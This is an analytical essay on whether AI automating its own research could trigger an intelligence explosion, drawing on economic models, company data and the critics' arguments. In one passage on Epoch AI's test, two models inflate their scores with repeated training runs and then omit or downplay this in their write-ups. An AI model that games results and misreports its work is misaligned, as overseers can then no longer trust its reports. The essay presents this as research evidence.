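Most central estimates of *r* are above 1, including the one for language models, the most relevant field. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

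Modest changes in the data can move these estimates of *r* across the threshold. Erdil and colleagues warn that there is often no obvious way to count researchers. For chess, one could count only the people working on the best programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. In a new field, the narrow count usually grows faster, which makes *r* look smaller. The rate of efficiency growth is just as uncertain. If it were tenfold a year instead of threefold, the *r* of 1.2 based on staff numbers would become 2.5.

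Forethought started with the estimates for individual fields and raised them to account for improvements those estimates omit, such as better fine-tuning and new capabilities. It thought each of these might raise *r* by up to a factor of two, and settled on a range of roughly 1 to 4. It then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where the stock of chips stops growing. These adjustments are educated guesses, and each is large enough to change whether the loop speeds up or slows down.

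### Experiments that need more chips

The estimate should be lower because computing power grew throughout the period these data cover, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from extra chips. An AI workforce on fixed hardware would add many researchers without adding chips for their experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that the outcome depends on how easily research labour can replace experimental compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute.

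| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion on fixed hardware |
|---|---|
| σ above 1: labour can largely replace compute | λ greater than β |
| σ equal to 1 | λ × labour's share of research effort greater than β |
| σ below 1: compute eventually limits research | β below 0 |

The condition in the middle row is enough to reverse the conclusion from most estimates of *r*. If labour's share is one half, *r* has to be above 2, and if it is one third, above 3, so an *r* of 1.89 would be too low in both cases. In the bottom row, the chips limit how much more labour can achieve, so progress can accelerate only if ideas get *easier* to find as software improves. If they did, a fixed number of human researchers could also set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

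They estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies responded by using far more of it per employee. The resulting elasticity of 2.58 suggests that labour and compute are good substitutes.

But experiments may have to grow along with the leading models, since a method that works on a small model can fail on a large one. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the calculation, replacing the amount of compute with the number of experiments on models near the size of the leading ones. These experiments had become more expensive relative to wages because the models grew faster than the price of computing fell. The estimate dropped to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that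 extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

So the same data support opposite conclusions, depending on what counts as an experiment. There are also only 27 observations, each covering one company for one year. The staff figures include people who do no research, and many of the wages are estimates from sources such as job advertisements. The weakest assumption is that research compute was always one third of training compute. The exact fraction doesn't matter, but if it changed over time, both estimates could be wrong. The second estimate is especially vulnerable, because a constant fraction means the number of large experiments a company could run never changed.

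Forethought gives several reasons why a large AI workforce might need fewer chips than human researchers do. The AIs could check experiments for mistakes before running them, stop them as soon as the result was clear, and concentrate on methods that need little compute, such as better prompting. OpenAI also predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

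These methods would help, but a one-off saving wouldn't remove the limit. If each experiment became a thousand times cheaper, a company could run a thousand times as many, but the number would then stop growing again. To remove the bottleneck on labour altogether, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments. More efficient algorithms wouldn't be enough if the company also used them to train larger leading models, because the experiments would have to grow too.

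### How strong the loop is now

The equation with *C* × *A* assumes that AI already does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues instead asked whether the loop could sustain itself at AI's present ability. In their model, it can do so only if three quantities multiply to more than 1: the returns to research effort, the response of research effort to AI capability, and the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency.

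They put the returns to research effort at about 1, because efficiency and the main research inputs had both roughly tripled each year. They used 6.5 for the response of capability to efficiency, which means that doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points to Epoch AI's index. The response of research productivity to capability must then be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index has to make AI research at least 15 per cent or so more productive. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

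This is essentially the same requirement as in the loss illustration. A gain of about 15 per cent per point, compounded over 4.5 points, roughly doubles research productivity each time effective compute doubles.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9 per cent per point, which compounds to a fourfold gain over 16 points. The index rose by that much between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. They assumed that AI made no difference to engineers' speed at the start of that period and made them four times as fast by the end, the figure Anthropic's staff reported in a survey.

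On these figures, the loop has a little over half the strength it needs. The fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge, and a twofold gain would give only 4 per cent per point. Engineers' time is also only one input to research. But the calculation is an average over the whole period, and recent points have probably added more than earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

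The threshold is also less certain than the gap between 9 and 15 per cent suggests. If the returns to research effort, *r*, were 1.89, as in Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models, each point would need to add only about 8 per cent, so the estimated 9 per cent would be just enough. The conclusion that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining therefore depends on a lower value of *r*, although the survey's probable exaggeration makes it more plausible.

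Even if the loop passed the threshold, it might not stay above it. Suppose half of a training run's compute goes to a process that AI can improve and the other half to one that it can't. Making the first process ten times as efficient makes the whole run 1.8 times as efficient, and improving it further can never make the run more than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help unevenly like this, which could produce growth spurts that end when the parts AI hasn't improved become the bottleneck.

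### More researchers and more capable ones

In Tadepalli's model, whether an explosion happens depends partly on this unevenness. Efficiency (how much research a given stock of chips can do) and capability (the share of research tasks AI can do) must both improve fast enough.

If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly, but people still have to do the rest, which limits the speed of research. Improving only capability lets AI do more kinds of work, but the same chips have to be divided among them. The calculation with *C* × *A* leaves out the delay from human work because it assumes that AI can already do everything.

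Tadepalli calculates a separate *r* for each. For efficiency, *r* is 1.07 (95 per cent range 0.45 to 2.52), because the compute needed to run a model at a given level of performance has fallen slightly faster than research staff have grown. Most earlier estimates used the compute needed to train models. The compute needed to run them is a better measure because it determines how many AI researchers a company can run.

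The estimate for capability is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22, and it took more steps to derive. Tadepalli started with METR's time horizons and attributed 46 per cent of their growth to software. Tadepalli then used the lengths of METR's tasks to estimate that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before.

That last step is the least convincing, because it assumes that research at AI companies resembles METR's tasks and that a task's length determines how hard it is for AI. Choosing which idea to pursue may take a person ten minutes and still be beyond an AI that can write code for a day. If so, the share of research that only people can do would shrink more slowly than the model implies.

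To combine the uncertainties, Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of plausible values and found that both conditions held in 49 per cent of them. That figure depends on the model and on the ranges Tadepalli chose, so it isn't the probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, so it can't address Whitfill and Wu's objection.

Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of the draws, and its growth rate was by far the largest source of uncertainty. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth did. Companies could narrow this uncertainty considerably by publishing how much compute their models need to reach fixed levels of performance.

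### The time each cycle takes

With an *r* of 1.4, the eighth doubling in the worked example would take about a week. But training a leading model can take three months or more. Equations like Jones's treat improvement as continuous, as if each discovery immediately made every AI researcher better, so they leave out this delay.

Ord uses "generation time" for the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop. If this time can't fall below some minimum, only a limited number of cycles can happen before any given date. Each cycle adds a finite improvement, so efficiency can't become infinite by that date, however large the improvements are. A mathematical singularity therefore requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many cycles to fit into a finite time. Cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on would all fit into two years, but cycles of 1, 1/2,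 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on would take infinitely long.

Progress can still accelerate without a singularity. Suppose every cycle takes three months, and the first four multiply efficiency by 2, 4, 8 and 16. Software would be 1,024 times as efficient after a year. This is faster than exponential growth, even though the length of a cycle never changes.

Ord considers a different pattern quite plausible, in which each cycle improves AI by a similar percentage and the cycles get shorter as AI takes over more of the work. If each cycle doubled efficiency and the cycles shortened from six months to a minimum of one week, progress would accelerate until efficiency was doubling every week, then continue at that pace until the software approached its limits. The difference between this and a singularity might not matter much to anyone living through it.

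The minimum is therefore very important, but there is little evidence about it. Some loops are very short, such as an AI rewriting its own instructions and tools, but Ord expects these to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Others are much longer, such as developing a new way to manufacture chips, which can take decades.

Forethought argues that training could get faster. If training became 30 times as efficient, a company could use part of the gain to finish its runs three times as fast and the rest to train with ten times as much effective compute. Companies would also have good reason to shorten their runs if models were likely to be outdated by the time they finished training. Forethought therefore expects training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

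That is reasonable if efficiency keeps improving, but using part of each gain to shorten training runs leaves less for making the next model better. In the worked example with an *r* of 1.4, the first six doublings take 118 days, enough time for only one three-month training run. Almost all of the improvement would have to come from changes that don't require a new model, such as fine-tuning the existing one or running it more efficiently. If those changes ran out early, progress would have to wait for the next training run, even with *r* well above 1.

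## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Walsh's best objection was that a system can be very good at tasks without being good at improving its own learning algorithm. In 2016, AI systems did almost no AI research, so nobody could test the objection. Ten years later, AI companies hand much of their research to AI agents and publish some figures on how well the agents perform.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

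In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it now had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. To find out how often agents succeed, OpenAI had an AI classifier review the tasks its researchers had given them. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would need and left out those with an uncertain outcome.

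A follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated how many tasks agents complete without any human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23 per cent | 46 per cent |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13 per cent | 35 per cent |

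The odds of success nearly tripled for the shorter tasks and rose 3.6-fold for the longer ones, so progress hasn't levelled off on tasks of these lengths. But results depend heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

Doubling an agent's success rate can more than double the time it saves. Suppose a researcher spends 20 minutes explaining a three-hour task to an AI agent and checking the result, and does the task personally if the agent fails. At a success rate of 23 per cent, the agent saves 12 per cent of the researcher's time on average, and at 46 per cent it saves 35 per cent.

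However, researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and this affects the success rate. The rate rises if they learn what agents are good at, even when the agents stay the same. It understates the agents' improvement if researchers start handing over harder work. People also still steer the agents a lot. In the six months before the September report, they stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

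The agents use a lot of compute. Tunguz, an investor, read from OpenAI's chart that the median researcher used $14 worth a day in late March, at the prices customers pay. That rose to over $600 by mid-August and to $2,400 in the November report. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the heaviest use at $23,000. Much of the 170-fold rise in median spending presumably paid for more tasks rather than more effort on each one, so it overstates what it cost to double the success rate.

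By August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. That isn't the same as tripling the staff because, as Tunguz points out, a single agent that runs around the clock gives about the same ratio, however little it achieves.

### Whole research projects

Agents do much worse when they have to run a project from the idea to the result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 GPU-hours each (hours of work by one AI chip) and no internet access. Epoch AI asked them to invent a technique for the later stages of training that would beat a strong existing one. It compared their results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

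On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain. But it also slowed training, and after adjusting for this, the part of the method that kept to the task achieved 15 per cent. Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, practically no improvement, according to the full report by Owen (2026).

Both models also exaggerated their results by repeating almost identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to look good by luck. Their transcripts show that both had predicted this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol left them out of its write-up. A human researcher would therefore have to check everything, which would use up some of the time the agents save.

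Implementing the idea was also difficult. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human paper during training, but neither matched the original method. Astra got the best score of any model by partly rebuilding the method from memory, while Fable 5.1 tried to build it and gave up after several failed experiments.

This is a single task, and a demanding one. A published method is a success picked from many attempts, so most human teams with 3,000 GPU-hours would probably fail to match it too. Owen and Bye also think models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

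In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions with no single target to beat. These were the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents also received computing credits and web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' work as conference reviewers would. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but R&D World reports that their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The reviewers criticised the experimental design, the unsupported conclusions and the writing.

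Two papers are a small sample, and reviewers who have already answered a question may judge a different approach harshly. Still, both papers fell well short. The agents failed at deciding which experiments to run and what the results meant, parts of research that a computer can't easily check.

Progress has been very fast on tasks where a computer can check the result. Anthropic regularly asks its new models to make some training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and that Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, an essay sceptical of an intelligence explosion, argues that such optimisation is useful but did not lead anyone to try training GPT-3. The tests by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues fit that view so far.

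### Much more code and a few more releases

When agents speed up one stage of the work, the final output may increase much less. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads didn't keep pace either, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026).

A gap of this size could arise because coding is only part of the work behind a release. Suppose writing code takes 36 per cent of the time needed for a release, and testing, design and decisions take the rest. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes, releases become 1.3 times as frequent. Even instant coding would make releases only 56 per cent more frequent. The gap could also have other causes, such as developers writing less useful code, or adding code to products they would have released anyway.

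In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis and colleagues apply the same reasoning, known as Amdahl's law, to AI research. OpenAI similarly expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more and more of its researchers' time.

We should be careful about using the amount of code produced to measure how much AI speeds up research. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were each contributing eight times as much code as in earlier years, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

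The ceiling in the example applies only if AI helps with coding alone, but at OpenAI, AI has started to relieve other bottlenecks. Several teams there have held office hours to help researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding office hours.

### The pace of progress at Anthropic

Other companies have published less detail than OpenAI, but *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* collects several of their statements. At Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Google says it uses AI in almost all its coding and technical design and, to varying degrees, in coming up with research ideas.

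Companies have also asked their staff how much faster AI makes them, but the answers are poor evidence. METR (2026), reviewing an Anthropic report from February, objected to the survey's small sample and framing, and noted that people find it hard to judge their own speed-up. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, a fourfold speed-up would mean Anthropic values its AI as much as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considered that very unlikely. Cunningham and colleagues used the same fourfold figure in estimating that the loop is still too weak to sustain itself.

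A better approach is to see whether the models themselves are improving faster. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them.

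The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

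If so, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI made it about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. If the same 80 per cent applies to that figure, AI made progress about 1.3 times as fast.

Outsiders can't check the 80 per cent figure because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help its competitors. METR disclosed the redactions and wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

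Anthropic's August risk report had been more cautious. According to Benzinga (2026), the company thought that AI had sped up its research significantly but not yet doubled its pace, and it was less confident of this than before because its tests were becoming too easy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

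Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated that researchers would have to be roughly ten times faster for progress to double. If better algorithms provide half the growth in effective compute, they have to improve three times as fast, because the growth from extra chips stays the same. If research depends equally on labour and experiments, tripling the rate of discovery on the same chips takes nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so maintaining it takes still more labour.

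Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up. Cotra finds this surprisingly close, although METR's doubts about surveys apply here too. In that case, making researchers ten times as fast would only double the pace of progress, a steeply diminishing return, though the loop could still accelerate.

### Spending, new methods or AI researchers

AI could explain faster progress, but so could companies' higher spending and new training methods. These explanations lead to different predictions.

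| Explanation | What it predicts that the others don't | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| More spending | Progress speeds up only where compute grows faster than before, and returns to its old pace when compute does | METR is confident that training compute doesn't explain the change at Anthropic |
| New training methods | Gains begin when companies adopt a method, are largest on tasks it can train, and fade once it uses much of the available compute | This fits the acceleration in 2024, but the gains haven't faded |
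| AI-assisted research | The pace keeps rising as AI gets better at research, even if compute and staff grow no faster than before | METR's estimate for Anthropic fits, but covers only about a year |

Epoch AI found that reasoning models drove the acceleration that began in 2024. In a forum comment, Popst points out that the acceleration began at least 18 months before AI could have helped researchers much with their code. Popst suspects that it is temporary, because companies were scaling up expensive new methods from a very low base. Given this timing, AI-assisted research can't have been the main cause of that acceleration, but it could explain a later one.

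Spending could explain some sudden jumps. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considers whether Anthropic trained Mythos Preview with an unusually large amount of compute, in which case later models might return to a slower pace. Its speculative figure of 10²⁷ operations was close to the industry's long-term trend, though possibly above Anthropic's own. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR concluded that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. That conclusion carries more weight because METR had access to Anthropic's data on training compute.

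But training is only one use of compute. OpenAI ran a record number of experiments per researcher in August, though the company notes that it also had far more compute available. The agents also run on chips, so AI-assisted research is partly another way of using more compute. If Anthropic doubled its pace by giving agents many more chips, an AI with a fixed supply couldn't get the same gain.

New methods are even harder to rule out as a cause, since AI may have helped to find them. METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. The sudden fall in loss at OpenAI in early 2026 may have come from fixing old problems with pretraining.

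The industry as a whole also shows little sign of a second acceleration. The best score on Epoch AI's index has climbed in a straight line since September 2024. OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily too, so the line should have steepened if AI-assisted research had doubled the pace everywhere. The choice of tests might hide some of the effect. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence on the top scores in Epoch AI's. METR's time horizons, which mostly measure software work, do show faster progress, doubling every 3.6 months according to Kinniment and colleagues.

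All these measures favour work that computers can check, and companies aim for high scores on them. The Interconnects essay describes laboratories paying for training data that looks almost identical to popular tests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest index scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

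On the public evidence, AI has probably made Anthropic's models improve faster at well-specified tasks, perhaps by a third to two-thirds. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much of this speedup would remain if compute stopped growing.

### What would count for or against the critics

A doubled pace doesn't by itself refute the critics, because they doubted that progress would keep accelerating, and this could be a one-off gain.

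The clearest evidence against the diminishing-returns objections would be progress that kept getting faster with compute and staff held constant. A company could test this by giving one team a fixed number of people and chips for a year, plus access to each new model as it came out. If the team doubled algorithmic efficiency in less time with each model, better AI would be overcoming the growing difficulty of the research. The chips that run the AI agents would have to count towards the limit, because otherwise the team could speed up just by running more agents.

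Even without such a test, the next few estimates of the pace at Anthropic will be informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists as one of METR's central conclusions that it saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. If that is right, the pace should rise well above twice its earlier level. It would be evidence for the critics if the pace stayed near double while researchers used many times more AI.

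Their case would also be stronger if the benefits levelled off as tasks became longer and harder to check. OpenAI's figures don't show this yet, but they cover only tasks of up to eight hours and exclude those with an uncertain outcome. Epoch AI plans to repeat its test of whole projects with more methods. If agents reach nearly 100 per cent on OpenAI's routine tasks and still achieve only 15 per cent of the gain from a human invention, Walsh's distinction between doing tasks well and improving the learning algorithm will have held up.

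## Vindicated, refuted or untested: the rival readings

AI agents now finish many routine research tasks but still fail at whole projects, so people disagree about the diminishing-returns objection to fast takeoff. Some think the scaling record proves it right, some think AI's abilities in 2026 prove it wrong, and others think nobody has tested it yet.

### The case that the critics were right

The most direct version comes from El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*. He argues that no system has improved itself in a sustained way in the sixty years since Good's essay. He says that scaling laws show no turning point, that people invented every major new method, and that each gain has cost more than the last. He concludes that progress came from ever larger budgets, and that this refutes the mechanism behind an intelligence explosion.

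His evidence on cost is a chart of AI research spending and scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects. Annual spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain in the score fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But by then the best models had little room left to improve on the exam. A rise of 16.1 points from a score of, say, 44 per cent removes 29 per cent of a model's mistakes, and a rise of 3.6 points from 88 per cent removes 30 per cent. So the gains could shrink like this even if models eliminated the same share of their mistakes each year. The spending figures probably also include money spent by many companies that never trained a leading model, because they come from firms that track investment across the industry.

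A second chart shows loss falling steadily, with no sign of acceleration. El Louadi calculated this loss by applying the 2020 scaling law to the growth in training compute, rather than measuring it. The line would look the same if AI systems had begun inventing better algorithms, because the calculation leaves algorithms out. The losses OpenAI published a year later are much less smooth and include a sudden fall in early 2026. That fall may have nothing to do with self-improvement, but El Louadi's method couldn't have detected it whatever the cause.

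El Louadi also assumes that each improvement should take less effort if an intelligence explosion is under way. But in the standard model of research, progress can accelerate even while each doubling of efficiency takes more work than the last. Both sides should therefore expect improvements to take more and more work, and they disagree about whether AI will supply it.

The remaining step is from "investment has driven progress so far" to "feedback won't drive it later". That inference would be good if AI had been doing much of the research and progress still hadn't sped up. But as late as March 2026, AI was completing only about 1 per cent of Anthropic's research and development work with little supervision. Almost none of the sixty years since Good's essay could have contained an intelligence explosion. El Louadi concedes that data through 2025 don't rule out later acceleration, which is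 hard to reconcile with calling the argument refuted.

A more careful case comes from the philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. His target is a strong claim, that the general intelligence of self-improving systems will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds ours by orders of magnitude. He gives five reasons for doubt:

- Such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence.
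- Good ideas become harder to find.
- A single bottleneck can slow the whole process.
- Resources and physical laws impose limits.
- Intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it.

Scaling laws play a small part in Thorstad's argument, and he discusses them mainly in a footnote that he added because a referee pressed him to. Only the last of his five reasons relies on similar evidence, a survey by Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration. In each field, exponentially more computing power brought only linear gains. Thorstad adds that the number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold in fifty years, yet few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. The other four reasons would hold even if scaling laws had turned out differently, so their success does little to confirm those reasons.

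Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. About a year later, METR published a candidate, the time horizon. Time horizons now grow about tenfold a year, while the compute used in leading training runs grows fivefold. But Thorstad also asked why a gain on any such measure should bring a proportional gain in the ability to design AI, and nobody has a convincing answer for time horizons.

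He compares research to fishing in a pond where people catch the easy fish first. Because the difficulty comes from the problems themselves, he argues, it will affect AI researchers as much as human ones, and even a slow decline in research productivity becomes very large over many cycles. That is true, but the workforce also grows over those cycles. If returns to research effort, *r*, are 1.4, then after ten doublings of efficiency the next doubling takes 141 times as much work as the first, while the same chips can run 1,024 times as many AI researchers.

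The philosopher David Chalmers argued that more intelligent designers build proportionally more intelligent machines, citing the difference between Alan Turing and an average person. Thorstad's best point is his reply that one example from the earliest days of computing, when easy improvements were plentiful, can't show that returns will hold up over many cycles. The same objection applies to METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast, because it covers only about a year. People who predict a sustained explosion therefore still have the burden of proof. But Thorstad also wrote that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", and his five reasons don't justify that much confidence.

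Nathan Lambert applied the objection to current AI research in a 2025 essay in his newsletter, Interconnects, arguing that progress depended too much on growing compute to become a self-sustaining loop. He expected a lot of progress but no obvious acceleration, and no AI intelligent enough to transform the nature of a field. The 2026 results in mathematics count against the prediction about transforming a field. METR's estimate for Anthropic counts against the forecast of no obvious acceleration, but the straight line on Epoch AI's index since September 2024 supports that forecast.

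In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert accepts that models will become central to their own development, but expects friction to increase, with a larger share of the work lost or duplicated as a company adds agents and compute. Unlike the scaling laws, this claim is about the self-improvement loop itself. Companies could test it by measuring how much progress each additional batch of agents brings.

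### The case that events refuted them

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago, sceptics in his field thought it wildly implausible that a superintelligence would emerge from a hacker's basement without warning. They said we would first see AI agents escaping containment and hacking websites, or AI solving the Clay Millennium Problems, and that would be the time to panic. Aaronson writes that these things have now happened, and he objects to people who respond by choosing a new sign to wait for. Gwern also complained, in *Scaling hypothesis revisited*, that many sceptics hadn't followed the results closely enough to appreciate how far models had come between 2015 and 2022.

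This is a fair criticism of anyone who named a warning sign and then ignored it. It counts against Hanson, who expected human-level AI to take at least a century, and Naam, who expected companies to do very little work on "strong" AI. It counts less against Walsh, who in 2016 thought superhuman intelligence was 30 or 40 years away, and Chollet, whose model allowed for progress as budgets grew.

Naam and Chollet assumed fixed resources in their most pessimistic calculations. Those calculations could still be correct for that case, but they were a poor guide to the decade that followed because companies increased training compute about fivefold a year.

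The sceptics Aaronson remembers were also partly right. They predicted many warnings before any takeover, and Aaronson traces the first signs to AlphaGo, a decade ago. Years of increasingly visible warnings are hard to reconcile with a sudden intelligence explosion in a basement.

A stronger argument would connect AI's new abilities to AI research, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offers one. He was "moderately bearish in the short term" in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025), but eleven months later, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expected AI to match or surpass the best human experts in every field by 2030.

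Mathematics changed his mind most. AI solved a Millennium Problem, although there is little evidence that it can ask deep questions or open up new fields. That is a serious limitation in mathematics, because mathematicians want understanding as well as proofs. AI companies mainly want to know whether a method improves models, so they could benefit enormously from a system that persistently tries new combinations of known ideas. Patel's example is the transformer, which the AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes people could have invented two years earlier.

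One critic, Cindy Wu, replied that most of the work is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't cheat on. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers that good measures already exist, such as loss on unseen text or how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game. He also cites a study with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, which found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining between 2019 and 2026 than better architectures did. Most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and better synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers can work on without expertise in other subjects.

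Epoch AI's October test is some evidence against Patel's argument, because the agents had a goal they could measure and the better one still achieved only 15 per cent of the human method's gain. Patel's forecast is about what AI will soon be able to do, so one test can't refute it, but the forecast depends on that share rising quickly.

### The case that nobody has tested the claim

In May 2022, Hanson wrote in *Foom Update* that the impressive new models had done "basically zero self-reflection or self-improvement", and so provided only weak evidence about much more advanced AI. He was replying to people who thought the models made a sudden takeoff more likely, but his point also applies to people who think scaling laws made one less likely. The diminishing-returns objection is about what happens when AI improves AI, and scaling laws only relate compute to performance.

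"Untested" is the best reading of the critics' central claim for the years up to about 2025. It has become less accurate since, because AI now does a noticeable share of the research at some companies and has probably sped it up. It also shouldn't be applied to the critics' other claims, because researchers don't need a self-improving AI to check how long human-level AI takes to arrive, whether progress is linear, or whether algorithms improve much.

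A more direct test may soon be possible. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 455* (2026) that a model might train its own successor from start to finish within a year or two, probably beginning with models well behind the leading ones. If several generations did this on the same hardware, researchers could see whether the percentage gains shrank with each generation, as they do in Naam's series.

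### The same test for Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky used the word "foom" for a fast takeoff in which one AI improves itself within weeks or hours until it is far more capable than anything else. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of the debate, covers some 700 pages of argument from 2008 to 2013. For each prediction, the reviewer asks whether Yudkowsky's or Hanson's followers would have been more surprised by what happened next.

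| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Reviewer's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What mainly drives progress? | Better algorithms | More computing power and accumulated knowledge | Hanson |
| Do improvements spread between projects? | Hardly | Easily, as designs become standard | Hanson |
| Is Cyc, a hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI or computer emulations of human brains? | AI | Emulations, by a small margin | Yudkowsky |
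| How many insights does human-level AI need? | About ten, or perhaps one or two | Thousands, mostly small | Unclear, leaning towards Hanson |

The review gives Hanson a slight advantage overall. Commenters disputed several of its judgements, including the one about sharing. They pointed out that companies usually train new language models from scratch, because models can't easily share what they have learned. Techniques spread between companies much more easily than learned knowledge does.

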